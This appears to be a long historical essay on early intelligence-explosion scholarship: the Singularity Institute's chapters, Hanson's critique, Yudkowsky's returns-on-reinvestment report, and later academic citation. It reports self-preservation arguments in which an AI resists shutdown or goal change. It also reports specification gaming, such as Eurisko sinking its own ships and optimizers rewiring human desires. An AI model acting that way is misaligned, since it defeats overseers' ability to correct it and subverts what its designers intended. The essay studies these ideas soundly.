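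Muehlhauser and Salamon avoided telling a detailed story about the future, because a story with many steps is improbable even if each step is likely. Ten independent steps that each have a 90% chance will all happen only 35% of the time. They argued instead that an intelligence explosion, like the evolution of eyes, could come about by many different routes. Ten independent routes that each have a 10% chance give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But the real routes aren't independent, because a collapse of society would block all of them and each has to end in a machine that can design better machines. Karnofsky thought the scenario needed too many unlikely things to happen together, in effect treating them as required steps rather than alternative routes.

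Muehlhauser and Salamon started from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they called "optimization power". Since one machine might do as well as another with much less computing, they followed Yudkowsky and defined intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Two chess programs they mentioned, Deep Blue in 1997 and Deep Junior in 2003, both played at the world champion's level, but Deep Blue used about 1.5 trillion instructions a second and Deep Junior used 0.015 trillion. If chess were the only goal that counted, Deep Junior would be 100 times as intelligent by this definition.

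This definition applies to people, animals and machines, and doesn't require consciousness. But it fits poorly with the rest of the chapter. When Muehlhauser posted a draft on LessWrong, one reader pointed out that extra hardware increases both a machine's optimization power and its resources, so it doesn't necessarily make the machine more intelligent. Another noted that bacteria might count as more intelligent than people because, although they achieve far less, they use so few resources. The authors conceded the hardware point in a footnote, but the main text still lists extra computing first among the advantages that could make AIs "vastly more intelligent" than people. This inconsistency does little harm to their argument, since the danger depends on what a machine can do, not how efficiently it does it.

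### When AI might arrive

Muehlhauser and Salamon reviewed the usual ways of predicting AI and trusted none of them. They argued that experts' long-range forecasts are often little better than laypeople's. In their view, faster hardware doesn't supply the missing software, although hardware trends are a better guide to whole brain emulation, because evolution has already produced the software. Progress may also come in spurts, just as someone extrapolating from an infant's progress in calculus might predict mastery in the year 3000 when the child will learn it at 17.

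They treated the arrival of AI as a yearly toss of a coin with an unknown weighting, starting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began. If the coin came up "AI" in 90% of years, the chance of 56 failures in a row would be 1 in 10⁵⁶. At 10%, it would be 0.3%, and at 1%, it would be 57%. The long wait is therefore strong evidence that AI won't arrive next year, but it barely distinguishes an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million.

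For more on this approach, Muehlhauser and Salamon referred readers to Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every weighting of the coin as equally likely. After *n* years without AI, the chance of another *m* years without it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). In 2012, with 56 years gone and 88 left until 2100, that was 57/145, or 39%, which leaves a 61% chance of AI by 2100. They didn't do this calculation themselves, and they warned that the result depends on where the count begins. One alternative they mentioned, counting from the first AGI conference in 2008, raises the chance to 95%. Because the result varies so much with the starting date, the method can't support much more than a refusal to rule AI out.

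They expected four things that might slow progress:

- an end to Moore's law
- a shortage of easy discoveries
- a collapse of society
- a decision by people not to build AI

They also listed factors that could speed up AI development: cheaper hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets, ideas from neuroscience, a growing number of scientists, employers' demand for cheap labour and a race to be first. They did not try to weigh these against the factors that could slow it down.

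The second list has aged well. They attributed the greatest advances in speech recognition and translation to huge collections of human examples, and over the following decade data and hardware did much to transform the rest of AI. The theoretical work they singled out as especially significant, Hutter's AIXI and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, has held up less well. The Gödel machine is a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was useful. No computer can run AIXI, and the approximation they described had learned only games such as noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pac-Man.

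The authors thought it would be wrong to be 90% confident that AI would arrive by 2100, and equally wrong to be 90% confident that it wouldn't, which leaves any probability between 10% and 90%. A reader of the draft had asked them to replace "a significant probability" with a probability distribution, but they kept the phrase and said the claim was reasonable, though not scientific.

### Digital minds and their subgoals

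The step from human-level AI to superintelligence rests on seven advantages that software would have over brains.

| Advantage | Human limit | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | 85–100 billion neurons | Fill a building with hardware |
| Speed | Nerve signals travel at 75 metres a second or less | Move to faster machines |
| Long chains of steps | About 100 steps in any rapid calculation | Run much longer sequences |
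| Copying | Each person has to learn separately | Copy a trained mind, skills included |
| Editing | Surgeons can't make precise, repeatable changes to a brain | Change one setting and test the result |
| Shared goals | Colleagues have aims of their own | Work with copies that want the same thing |
| Rationality | People's goals are inconsistent | Carry out the best plan, however tedious |

The evidence for AI's advantages over humans is uneven. Muehlhauser and Salamon cited a correlation of 0.35 between brain size and IQ in humans, so size accounts for only about 12% of the variation in IQ. Copying is a more convincing advantage. A person who takes a course improves only their own work, but if one AI becomes 10% better at earning money, its owner can replace all their other AIs with copies of it.

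A reader of the draft doubted that copies would be so good at research, because they would have the same interests and follow up the same references. A billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. The printed chapter does not answer this objection. Its authors could have replied that an owner would edit the copies to think differently, though the more the copies differed, the less certain it would be that they still shared the same goals.

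Muehlhauser and Salamon then asked what such machines would try to do. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. For example, an AI that wants only to prove as many theorems as possible will prove none after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It will prove fewer if someone gives it a new goal, so it has a reason to protect the one it has. It also has a reason to improve its reasoning and get more computers, because both would help it prove more. The same argument applies to an AI that wants to make paperclips or cure diseases.

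Other reasons can outweigh these reasons for action. One reader asked whether an AI would sacrifice itself to save two copies with similar goals. The argument implies that it should, because its own survival matters only as a means to its goals. The paper also acknowledged a few cases, identified by Bostrom, in which an AI might want to change its final goals.

Self-improvement is the subgoal that could set off the explosion Good described. A footnote crediting Hanson explains why its effect might be small for a long time and then suddenly large. Suppose machines do their share of the design work instantly and people do the rest at their normal speed. Raising the machines' share from 50% to 51% increases the overall speed from 2 to 2.04 times the original, but raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, from 50 to 100 times the original. At 100%, human speed no longer limits the work.

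The authors did not discuss how fast the explosion would be or whether a single machine would become dominant. They recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means ensuring that work on AI safety advances faster than work on AI capabilities. One reader replied that developers who held back on their own would lose their lead to others. The chapter doesn't explain how to get rivals to cooperate.

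### Hanson's comment

Robin Hanson's two-page comment follows the chapter in the book. He had argued in his reply to Chalmers that conflict with machines would be ordinary conflict between generations. In the comment he demonstrated this by replacing "machines" and "AI" in Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning with "descendants", and "humans" with "we". The warning still read naturally, as an old generation's fear that a more capable young one wouldn't preserve what it valued. Hanson concluded that it hardly mattered whether the descendants were "machines or biological meat".

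Hanson called Muehlhauser and Salamon's proposed remedy "value totalitarianism". Political totalitarians give up economic growth to keep political control, and he thought Muehlhauser and Salamon would similarly give up growth in capability until they could be sure of controlling values. For this to work, AI with a transparent design would have to be early and efficient. Every team would also have to adopt good values, or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. Hanson doubted that this was feasible and distrusted the concentration of power it would require, but he conceded that it belonged among the options.

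The comparison with generations understates the danger. Children inherit their parents' biology and usually grow up with them, so even rebellious children want food, company and a habitable planet. The machines that worried Muehlhauser and Salamon might want none of these. In a footnote answering Hanson's earlier article, they pointed out that this transfer of power could end the human species.

Hanson's criticism of the remedy was stronger. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that a Friendly AI with enough of a lead "could permanently prevent the creation of unsafe AIs". It would need the power to stop any laboratory in the world, forever, and they didn't say who would choose its values or how anyone could correct a mistake. In their chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm wanted an AI whose values allowed for moral progress, which partly addresses the worry about brainwashing but not the worry about power.

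Some of the words Hanson quoted are missing from the printed chapter, so he was probably working from a draft. In the version he quoted, people couldn't negotiate with the machines because they had nothing to offer that the machines couldn't produce more effectively themselves. This is poor economics, since two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The printed version only compares people's position to that of chimpanzees or dolphins, which removes the mistake but supports the claim with an analogy instead of a reason.

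### What changed between the web and the book

Muehlhauser had first posted parts of the chapter on LessWrong, then a full draft while it was under peer review. A short passage that shows how the text developed begins with the claim that uncertainty is not a "get out of prediction free" card.

- In the early web version, the authors addressed the reader directly. You will or won't save for retirement, encourage brain emulation or support work on AI risk, and the outcome depends partly on whether AI comes soon. They asked whether you should plan for even odds of AI within 30 years, or were 99% sure it wouldn't come.
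- In the full draft, "you" became "we", and funding for AI safety research joined the list of decisions.
- A LessWrong reader found the draft unclear and suggested a replacement. We still have to make these decisions, and making them either way "already implies some sort of prediction", since someone who won't fund safety research presumably doesn't think AI is near.
- The printed chapter uses the reader's wording almost unchanged and adds a citation of Bostrom.

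The final version is easier to follow, but its reasoning is worse. Someone might expect AI soon and still refuse to fund safety research because they doubt it would help. The early version also included a useful request for readers to estimate the odds themselves.

Other readers suggested smaller improvements. To explain why research might speed up, Muehlhauser and Salamon had imagined a man digging a ditch, joined by 20 more diggers who had all taken amphetamines. A reader suggested backhoes, which appear in the published book. Another asked what it meant for experts to do little better than "chance" when predicting a date, and the printed text compares them with laypeople instead. Muehlhauser and Salamon had also written that if the first attempt to make AI safe failed, there might be no second. A reader objected that people had already failed a million times without disaster, so they limited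 the warning to the first superhuman AI.

The early version already cited dozens of works, so the authors had done most of the scholarship before any referee saw the chapter. They thanked anonymous reviewers, and Muehlhauser said elsewhere that referees had improved both chapters, but the changes that can be traced came from forum readers. This supports the sceptic who argued in June 2012 that a well-organised web document could have most of the virtues of a paper. Muehlhauser could fairly answer that nobody would have written the document without a publisher's deadline and standards.

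The academic form also had a drawback. One reader, who had never read an article about AI before, found the discussion of Friendly AI compelling but thought the opening list of things the authors were not claiming made them sound defensive. Specialists tired of bold predictions about the singularity may have needed that list.

### Why a literal optimizer defeats simple moral rules

Muehlhauser and Helm's "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (2012), which Springer printed under its original title, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", dealt with what goals to give a machine that nobody could stop. In an early abstract, they had promised "a brief digression" on people's intuitions about intelligence. In the chapter, this became an argument for avoiding the word "intelligence". People associate it with honesty and other good qualities, and even the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had cited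 the lower crime rate among people with high IQs as partial evidence that machines might be more moral than humans. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore wrote about a "machine superoptimizer", which is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are.

"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" asks readers to imagine a genie that will return in 50 years and demand a complete set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. The paper calls it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. The genie has "superpower", so it will find efficient methods that nobody expected. It also has "literalness", so it will follow the exact specification and ignore common sense. The paper argues that philosophers have found repugnant consequences in every moral theory so far, and that the genie would bring them about.

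| Instruction | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise human pleasure | Alter people's brains so that lying still on the ground feels perfect |
| Maximise reward signals of any kind | Fill space with tiny minds, each registering the highest possible score |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people to want something easy to provide |
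| Obey a list of rules | Find loopholes, delete the rules, or build new machines without them |
| Learn ethics from examples | Learn the wrong lesson from a coincidence in the examples |

According to the neuroscience research they cited, small regions of the brain called hedonic hotspots produce pleasure by adding a "pleasure gloss" to otherwise neutral sensations, so pleasure is not itself a sensation. If programmers defined pleasure as this gloss, the machine could apply it to any experience and would have no reason to provide music or friendship. A machine designed to satisfy desires could not satisfy them all, because one person's desires are often inconsistent and different people want things that only one of them can have. The machine could avoid both problems by changing what people want.

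Muehlhauser and Helm illustrated the danger of learning from examples by quoting a story about an army that trained a neural network to recognise tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well even on pictures that were not in its training set, but failed on new pictures taken in the same forest. The original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The story is probably a legend, since nobody seems to have found the original experiment, but machine learning systems do make this kind of mistake.

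Muehlhauser later found a real example of a literal optimizer that he wished he had included. In 1981 Doug Lenat gave his program Eurisko the rules of a war game in which players designed fleets with an imaginary budget of a trillion dollars. While human players built conventional navies, Eurisko spent the money on a huge number of small, immobile ships with powerful weapons and no defences, and won. The next year the organisers made a fleet's average agility count, so Eurisko sank its own damaged ships to keep the average up, and won again. One reader of the draft had thought the genie added little to the argument. Eurisko would have been a better illustration for AI researchers.

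The argument has two gaps. Muehlhauser and Helm tested only a few theories and, for lack of space, invited readers to test many others themselves, including virtue ethics and contractarianism, which bases morality on agreement. They also relied on readers disliking the outcomes, but a committed hedonist might accept a universe full of tiny, blissful minds. Their practical conclusion is modest and holds despite both gaps, since nobody should give an unstoppable machine a moral theory whose results most people would regret.

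"Literalness" now looks like the weaker of the genie's two properties, because today's language models usually understand what people mean by a loosely worded request. But understanding the meaning doesn't ensure that a model will act on it, and a system trained to obtain a high score may still exploit the difference between the score and what its designers wanted.

### From the neuroscience of desire to ideal preferences

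If no existing theory is adequate, programmers might try to copy people's values directly. Muehlhauser and Helm used psychology to show how hard this would be. In one experiment, researchers asked men to choose the more attractive of two women from their photographs. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the pictures and handed the man the one he had rejected. Very few of the men noticed, and the others explained why they preferred the woman they had just turned down. One man who had chosen a solemn woman was handed the other picture and said he liked her smile.

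Muehlhauser and Helm also cited studies in which faint smells or a feeling of cleanliness changed people's moral judgements. Other researchers have since had trouble reproducing some of these effects, so this is the least reliable part of their case. The chapter doesn't depend on it, because the experiment with the faces also supports the claim that people know their own reasons poorly.

The review papers presented neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, as grounds for some hope. Researchers had found neurons in primates whose firing rates represent how much the animal values each available action. But more than one system contributes to these values. A "model-free" system repeats whatever brought a reward before, while a "model-based" system predicts what an action will lead to. The two can value the same action differently, which might explain why people's choices are inconsistent.

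In the chapter's most original proposal, Muehlhauser and Helm suggested using neuroscience to find out which decision-making system produced each of a person's choices. Suppose Mary eats cake on seven evenings out of ten and fruit on the other three. An existing algorithm for learning preferences would treat the inconsistency as random error and conclude that she prefers cake. But if the cake came from habit and the fruit from deliberation, her underlying preference may be for fruit.

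A brain scan could at most show which system produced a choice. It couldn't show that Mary's deliberation, rather than her habits, reflects what she really wants. Muehlhauser and Helm assumed that people would side with the model-based system if they understood their own brains. For this they again needed philosophy, and they turned to ideal preference theories, the views about informed desire that Muehlhauser had already compared with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

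They thought this approach might remove contradictions from people's values, simplify those values, and bring different people closer to agreement. For example, Mary may want cake but wish she didn't, and an AI that consulted her improved preferences could take that into account. But they left the hardest questions open, including whose values to extrapolate, by what procedure, and whether a computer could do it without harming anyone. They divided these questions among economists, neuroscientists, philosophers and decision theorists. One LessWrong reader wrote that this list made it look as if the institute might finally know how to use more money.

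Another reader complained that the draft spent a long time on the problem and then "just ends". The printed chapter has a three-sentence conclusion. Its last sentence quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom the book mistakenly cites as "Daniel (2006)".

### The survey of responses

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk: A Survey", the 2013 report that later appeared in *Physica Scripta*, covers the remedies that Muehlhauser and Salamon had passed over in a few paragraphs. After summarising why AGI might be catastrophic, Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposed responses into three groups:

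- **Action by society**, such as regulating research, giving up the technology, enhancing human abilities or bringing AGIs into the legal and economic system. Doing nothing is also in this group.
- **External constraints** on an AGI's behaviour, such as confining it or having other AGIs police it.
- **Internal constraints**, meaning designs that make an AGI safe because of its own goals or structure. Friendly AI belongs here.

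### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky wrote the other 2013 report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", and didn't submit it to a journal. He recommended Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter to readers who wanted a compact overview, and focused on how fast an intelligence explosion would go, a question they had set aside. He and Hanson had argued about this on a blog in 2008, and MIRI republished the exchange as a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

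In the report, Yudkowsky identified the central issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". When a mind uses its thinking to build a better mind, the question is how much better the next one will be. An example shows why the answer matters. Suppose every 100 units of research make an AI 10% more capable, so that after 48 improvements it is about 97 times as capable as it was at the start. A human team does 100 units a month throughout. An AI that does its own research starts at the same rate but works 10% faster after each improvement.

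| Cost of each new improvement | Time for the human team | Time for the self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 4 years | 11 months |
| 10% more than the last | 80 years | 4 years |
| 21% more than the last | About 3,700 years | 80 years |

Reinvestment helps at every level of difficulty, but it produces something like an explosion only if the difficulty of improvements rises slowly enough. At 10%, the AI doubles its ability about every seven months. At 21%, each improvement takes longer than the one before. The example also shows why Yudkowsky objected to simply extending past trends. Nearly all of those trends come from what people achieved while human brains stayed the same, as in the column for the human team.

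He looked for evidence about the actual returns in human evolution, Moore's law and the history of chess programs, and found that people could interpret the same evidence in very different ways. He therefore proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a formal curve, so that people could use the historical evidence to rule some curves out. In the report he mostly called for these curves and didn't supply them. A referee might well have objected to this, but it suited a technical report meant to interest other people in doing the work.

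Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill later divided the problem further in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguishing between AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips and AI that helps manufacture more chips. Software can improve fastest because it doesn't require building factories first.

There is now evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data from Anthropic, an AI company, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it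 could accelerate other developers, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

According to METR's estimate, the feedback that Muehlhauser and Salamon predicted has begun, more than 70 years before the end of the period they considered. It is less clear how far it will go. By the arithmetic in their footnote, machines can double the speed of research by doing half of the work, but they have to do three quarters of it to double the speed again. METR's estimate also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question, because one doubling can't show how quickly further improvements will become harder to make.

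## Which academics took up the subject, and why

By 2026 many academics were writing about an intelligence explosion or about AI as a threat to human survival. Whether the Singularity Institute's papers drew them in depends partly on what counts as being drawn in. In order of increasing commitment, an academic might:

- cite an early text on the subject
- write a reply to one
- keep publishing on the subject
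- change the direction of their research

A change of research direction is much better evidence than a citation or a reply that an academic was persuaded of the subject's importance, because it takes years and can damage a career. A citation may take a minute and mean only that the author needed a reference for a familiar claim. A reply can come from someone who thinks the whole subject is a distraction, as Dennett's and McDermott's replies to Chalmers did. But a change of direction doesn't show what persuaded the academic. The best evidence for that is the academics' own accounts and the dates, since a paper can't have drawn in someone who was already writing about the subject when it appeared.

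### Nine academics

The table rates nine academics' interest in the subject as a whole, whether or not the institute influenced it.

| Academic | Involved before 2010? | First known involvement | How far they went | Known route or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Chalmers, philosopher | Yes | Early 1990s, as a graduate student | Kept publishing | Invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit |
| Marcus Hutter, AI theorist | Yes | AGI research from about 2000 | Kept publishing | His own theory of universal AI |
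| Robin Hanson, economist | Yes | 1990s | Kept publishing | His own work on economic growth |
| Bill Hibbard, computer scientist | Yes | 2001 | Changed direction | Published his own views, then argued with the institute |
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist | Yes | Mid-1990s, in his textbook | Changed direction | His own question about what would happen if AI succeeded |
| Max Tegmark, physicist | No | 2010–11 | Changed direction | Joined the institute's advisory board |
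| Huw Price, philosopher | No | 2011 | Changed direction, mainly as an organiser | Conversation with Jaan Tallinn |
| Murray Shanahan, computer scientist | No | 2012 | Kept publishing | Wrote a commentary on Chalmers |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | No | 2012 or earlier | Changed direction | Wrote a commentary on Chalmers |

Five of the nine were involved in the subject before 2010, and none is known to have come to it through a paper the institute published between 2010 and 2013. In a footnote to his 2010 paper, Chalmers listed Bostrom, Hanson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Douglas Hofstadter as academics who had already discussed the singularity. Hofstadter had organised a symposium on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999, before the institute existed, and another at Stanford the next year.

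Hibbard, who works at the University of Wisconsin, argued with the institute for nine years before he joined it. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a running chronology of his work, dates his first publication on intelligent machines to February 2001. He criticised the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI in 2003 and its theory of "collective volition", an early name for CEV, in 2005. In June 2006 he replied to an article by Yudkowsky on the risks of AI, probably a draft of the chapter that Oxford University Press published two years later.

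In December 2012 the institute gave Hibbard its prize for the best safety paper at that year's AGI conference and made him a research associate. Two years later he and Muehlhauser published "Exploratory Engineering in AI" in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine that Muehlhauser had feared would reject his article with Bostrom. Through the article, the institute gained an academic co-author and a large audience of computer scientists. Hibbard had been publishing on the subject for more than a decade by then, so his interest in it predated the joint article.

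Russell's interest also began early. The first edition of his textbook with Norvig, in the mid-1990s, included a section on what would happen if AI succeeded, and the 2009 edition cited Yudkowsky. He made the problem central to his research much later, and in 2019 he published a book about it, *Human Compatible*. Hibbard wrote that the book vindicated ideas in his own prizewinning paper, but that doesn't mean Russell had read the paper.

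Tegmark and Price came to the subject through personal contacts. In its July 2011 appeal, the Singularity Institute told donors that Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, had joined its advisory board since the beginning of 2010. His interest seems to have gone beyond lending his name, since he later co-founded the Future of Life Institute and wrote *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the future of AI.

Price, who had worked mainly on time and the philosophy of physics, has recalled sharing a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, who told him he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. In 2012 Price, Tallinn and the astrophysicist Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes the dangers of AI as the centre's main topic. Tallinn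 was one of the Singularity Institute's best-known donors, so its ideas reached Price through conversation rather than through its publications.

Shanahan and Yampolskiy are the academics most likely to have been drawn in by a paper, and that paper was Chalmers's. Shanahan, of Imperial College London, followed his commentary with a short book on the singularity in 2015. Yampolskiy, whose doctorate was on behavioural biometrics, wrote papers with two of the institute's associates, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala. He then helped edit the second Springer volume and was still publishing on AI risk in the 2020s. Ideally, outreach through co-authorship leads an academic to take up the subject with somebody from the institute and continue without them. Yampolskiy comes close to this, but he had already started, since his article on confining an AI came out before either joint paper.

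The institute's potential audience was very small. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, recalled that he and his co-editors had invited virtually every scientist and philosopher who had studied the singularity to write for *Singularity Hypotheses*, yet the book had only 20 chapters. He also recalled that nobody who took part in his 2009 and 2010 conference tracks had argued that AI risks should be ignored. The institute's speakers were addressing people who had chosen to attend and needed little persuasion.

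### Three readers who named a text

The clearest testimony that papers attracted people is Muehlhauser's 2012 statement that Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny had come to existential risk through Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003. Bostrom argued that a civilisation spread across many galaxies could support so many lives that every delay in reaching that stage is an enormous loss. Extinction would lose all those lives, so he reckoned that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

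This is good evidence that a short, rigorous paper can change what people work on. Beckstead studied the far future as a philosopher and later gave out grants for work on it. Matheny later ran an American intelligence research agency and then the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation. Both were valuable recruits, though neither made his career as a professor.

But it's weak evidence for the institute's own papers. Bostrom was an academic philosopher, and "Astronomical Waste" is about why extinction matters and contains very little about AI. Someone persuaded by it might have chosen to work on pandemics. The paper also appeared seven years before the institute's publishing effort began. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky's two Oxford chapters had influenced many of the people he was surveying, but those were also older work.

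The third reader was Evan Williams, the philosopher whose dissertation drew on *Creating Friendly AI*. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* described what was evidently the same dissertation, written at Rutgers University, whose philosophy department ranked second in the world by the usual measure. Williams asked how people should act when they are unsure which values are right, and looked for strategies that would help with a wide range of goals. The dissertation's introduction gave more space to *Creating Friendly AI* than to Mill or Rawls.

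*Creating Friendly AI* was ten years old by then, and no journal had reviewed it. This long, eccentric web document had done what Muehlhauser hoped journal articles would do, and with a philosopher well placed to judge it. The commenter still wanted the institute to publish in journals, perhaps because few philosophers would be as patient as Williams.

Beckstead was also at Rutgers, so he and Williams may have heard about these texts from each other or from the same friends. Their cases are therefore not quite independent evidence. Even people who remember which text convinced them may have needed someone to recommend it first.

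### What later papers cite

If the papers of 2010–2013 took as long to have an effect as *Creating Friendly AI* did, that effect should have been visible by the early 2020s. Reference lists are better evidence of it than citation totals, because they show which texts an author chose when several made the same point.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is a useful test because he is a sceptic with no reason to flatter the institute. He argued against the case for an intelligence explosion in 2024, and in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) he argued against the claim that AI systems would try to take power from people. Ord, a more sympathetic philosopher at Oxford, examined the mathematics of self-improving AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The table shows which early texts they cited.

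| Early text | Where it appeared | Thorstad, 2024 | Thorstad, 2026 | Ord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Institute's website | No | No | Yes |
| Omohundro, "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) | Conference proceedings | No | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky's two Oxford chapters (2008) | Academic book | No | No | No |
| Chalmers, "The Singularity" (2010) | Journal | Yes | No | Yes |
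| Bostrom, "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) | Journal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commentaries on Chalmers (2012) | Journal | Five | None | None |
| The institute's four chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013) | Academic book | None | None | None |
| Other chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013) | Academic book | Three | None | None |
| Yudkowsky, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) | Institute's website | Yes | No | No |
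| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Academic book | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only *Superintelligence* is on all three lists. The institute's two review chapters, one by Muehlhauser and Salamon and the other by Muehlhauser and Helm, are on none of them. Thorstad knew of the book that contained both chapters, since in 2024 he took his definition of the singularity hypothesis from its editors and cited its chapters by Horvitz and Selman, Modis, and Loosemore and Goertzel. He also cited five commentaries on Chalmers, but not Shulman and Bostrom's.

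Academics took up the institute's unreviewed work more than its reviewed work. Thorstad credited the best-known argument for existential risk from AI to Bostrom's book and to "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which Yudkowsky never sent to a journal. Ord cited *Creating Friendly AI* for the term "recursive self-improvement". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives Good's definition of an intelligence explosion alongside Yudkowsky's, which is framed in terms of the returns from using thought to improve thinking.

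Differences in originality explain this better than differences in peer review. Muehlhauser and Salamon set out to summarise other people's arguments, and later authors cited the originals or Bostrom's longer summary instead. For example, the claim that AIs with very different goals would all seek power and resources appeared in Omohundro's conference paper, Bostrom's journal article, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter. Thorstad and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) both cite Omohundro and Bostrom for it.

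Thorstad needed an exact statement to criticize, so he quoted Bostrom's. He accepted that power would be useful for a wide range of goals but questioned whether intelligent agents would therefore pursue it. He wrote that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A catastrophe requires an even stronger desire for power, strong enough that agents would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

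Thorstad's objection applies equally to Muehlhauser and Salamon. In the same article, he discussed an AI that cures cancer as fast as possible by giving everyone on Earth tumours and testing drugs on them. He took the example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, though Muehlhauser and Helm had made the same point in 2012 with their Golem Genie. He put the example to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine would be too literal to understand the request, but a model's answer in conversation is limited evidence of what it would do with real power.

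Other academics also tend to start with Bostrom. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, an agenda for philosophers and other researchers, lists earlier attempts to describe how AI could cause a catastrophe, none of them older than *Superintelligence*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) opens with *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) credits Chalmers with an influential argument for an intelligence explosion. For the idea that there are many separate paths to catastrophe, it cites a 2018 work by Sotala, once a paid researcher at the Singularity Institute, and a 2016 one by Barrett and Baum. Muehlhauser and Salamon had made much the same argument in their chapter on an intelligence explosion.

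Muehlhauser had hoped that academics would cite the papers and pass the ideas on to one another. These lists contain no sign of that, at least for the two review chapters. People may still have read the papers without citing them. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, for example, may have persuaded some readers who later cited something more famous.

### The question the symposium missed

Chalmers's paper has lasted better. In 2024 Thorstad examined whether the ability to design intelligent systems keeps pace with intelligence, a question the 2012 commentators had neglected.

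Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later one takes longer to catch. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of the computer industry's research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry needed far more people and money to keep Moore's law going. AI design may be similar. Thorstad also pointed out how much growth some proponents expect. In a model from Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months, and would be infinite at 18.

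Economists had already studied how ideas become harder to find, and their equations also allow for an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) considered what would happen once AI did all the research on AI software. Better software would provide more or better automated researchers, but further discoveries would become harder. They called the balance between these effects *r*. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers outweigh the added difficulty and progress speeds up, but if it is below 1, progress fades.

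Estimates from three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues used averages of these estimates to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. They warned that a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent this. The estimates also come from years when researchers were using rapidly growing amounts of computing power, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from hardware.

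Yudkowsky asked for formal curves of this kind in 2013, but Chan and colleagues took their equation from the economics of innovation, where economists had used versions of it since the 1990s. Economists would probably have applied it to AI eventually even if he had not asked.

Ord's connection to the earlier literature is more direct. In 2010 Chalmers had imagined machines that each design a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, giving infinitely many generations within four years. Ord showed that the shrinking intervals are essential. If each generation took a full year, gains of 10% would produce only exponential growth. Capability can grow towards infinity in a finite time only if the time between generations falls towards zero, and he expected some minimum time to prevent that. Training a leading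 model, for instance, can take three months or more.

He still thought that growth could be dangerously fast, since a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. Ord cited Chalmers, but for earlier mathematical models he cited computer scientists such as Ray Solomonoff, who wrote about the time scale of AI in 1985. An academic literature on the singularity, though neglected, already existed when the institute tried to create one.

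### A book, a conference and better machines

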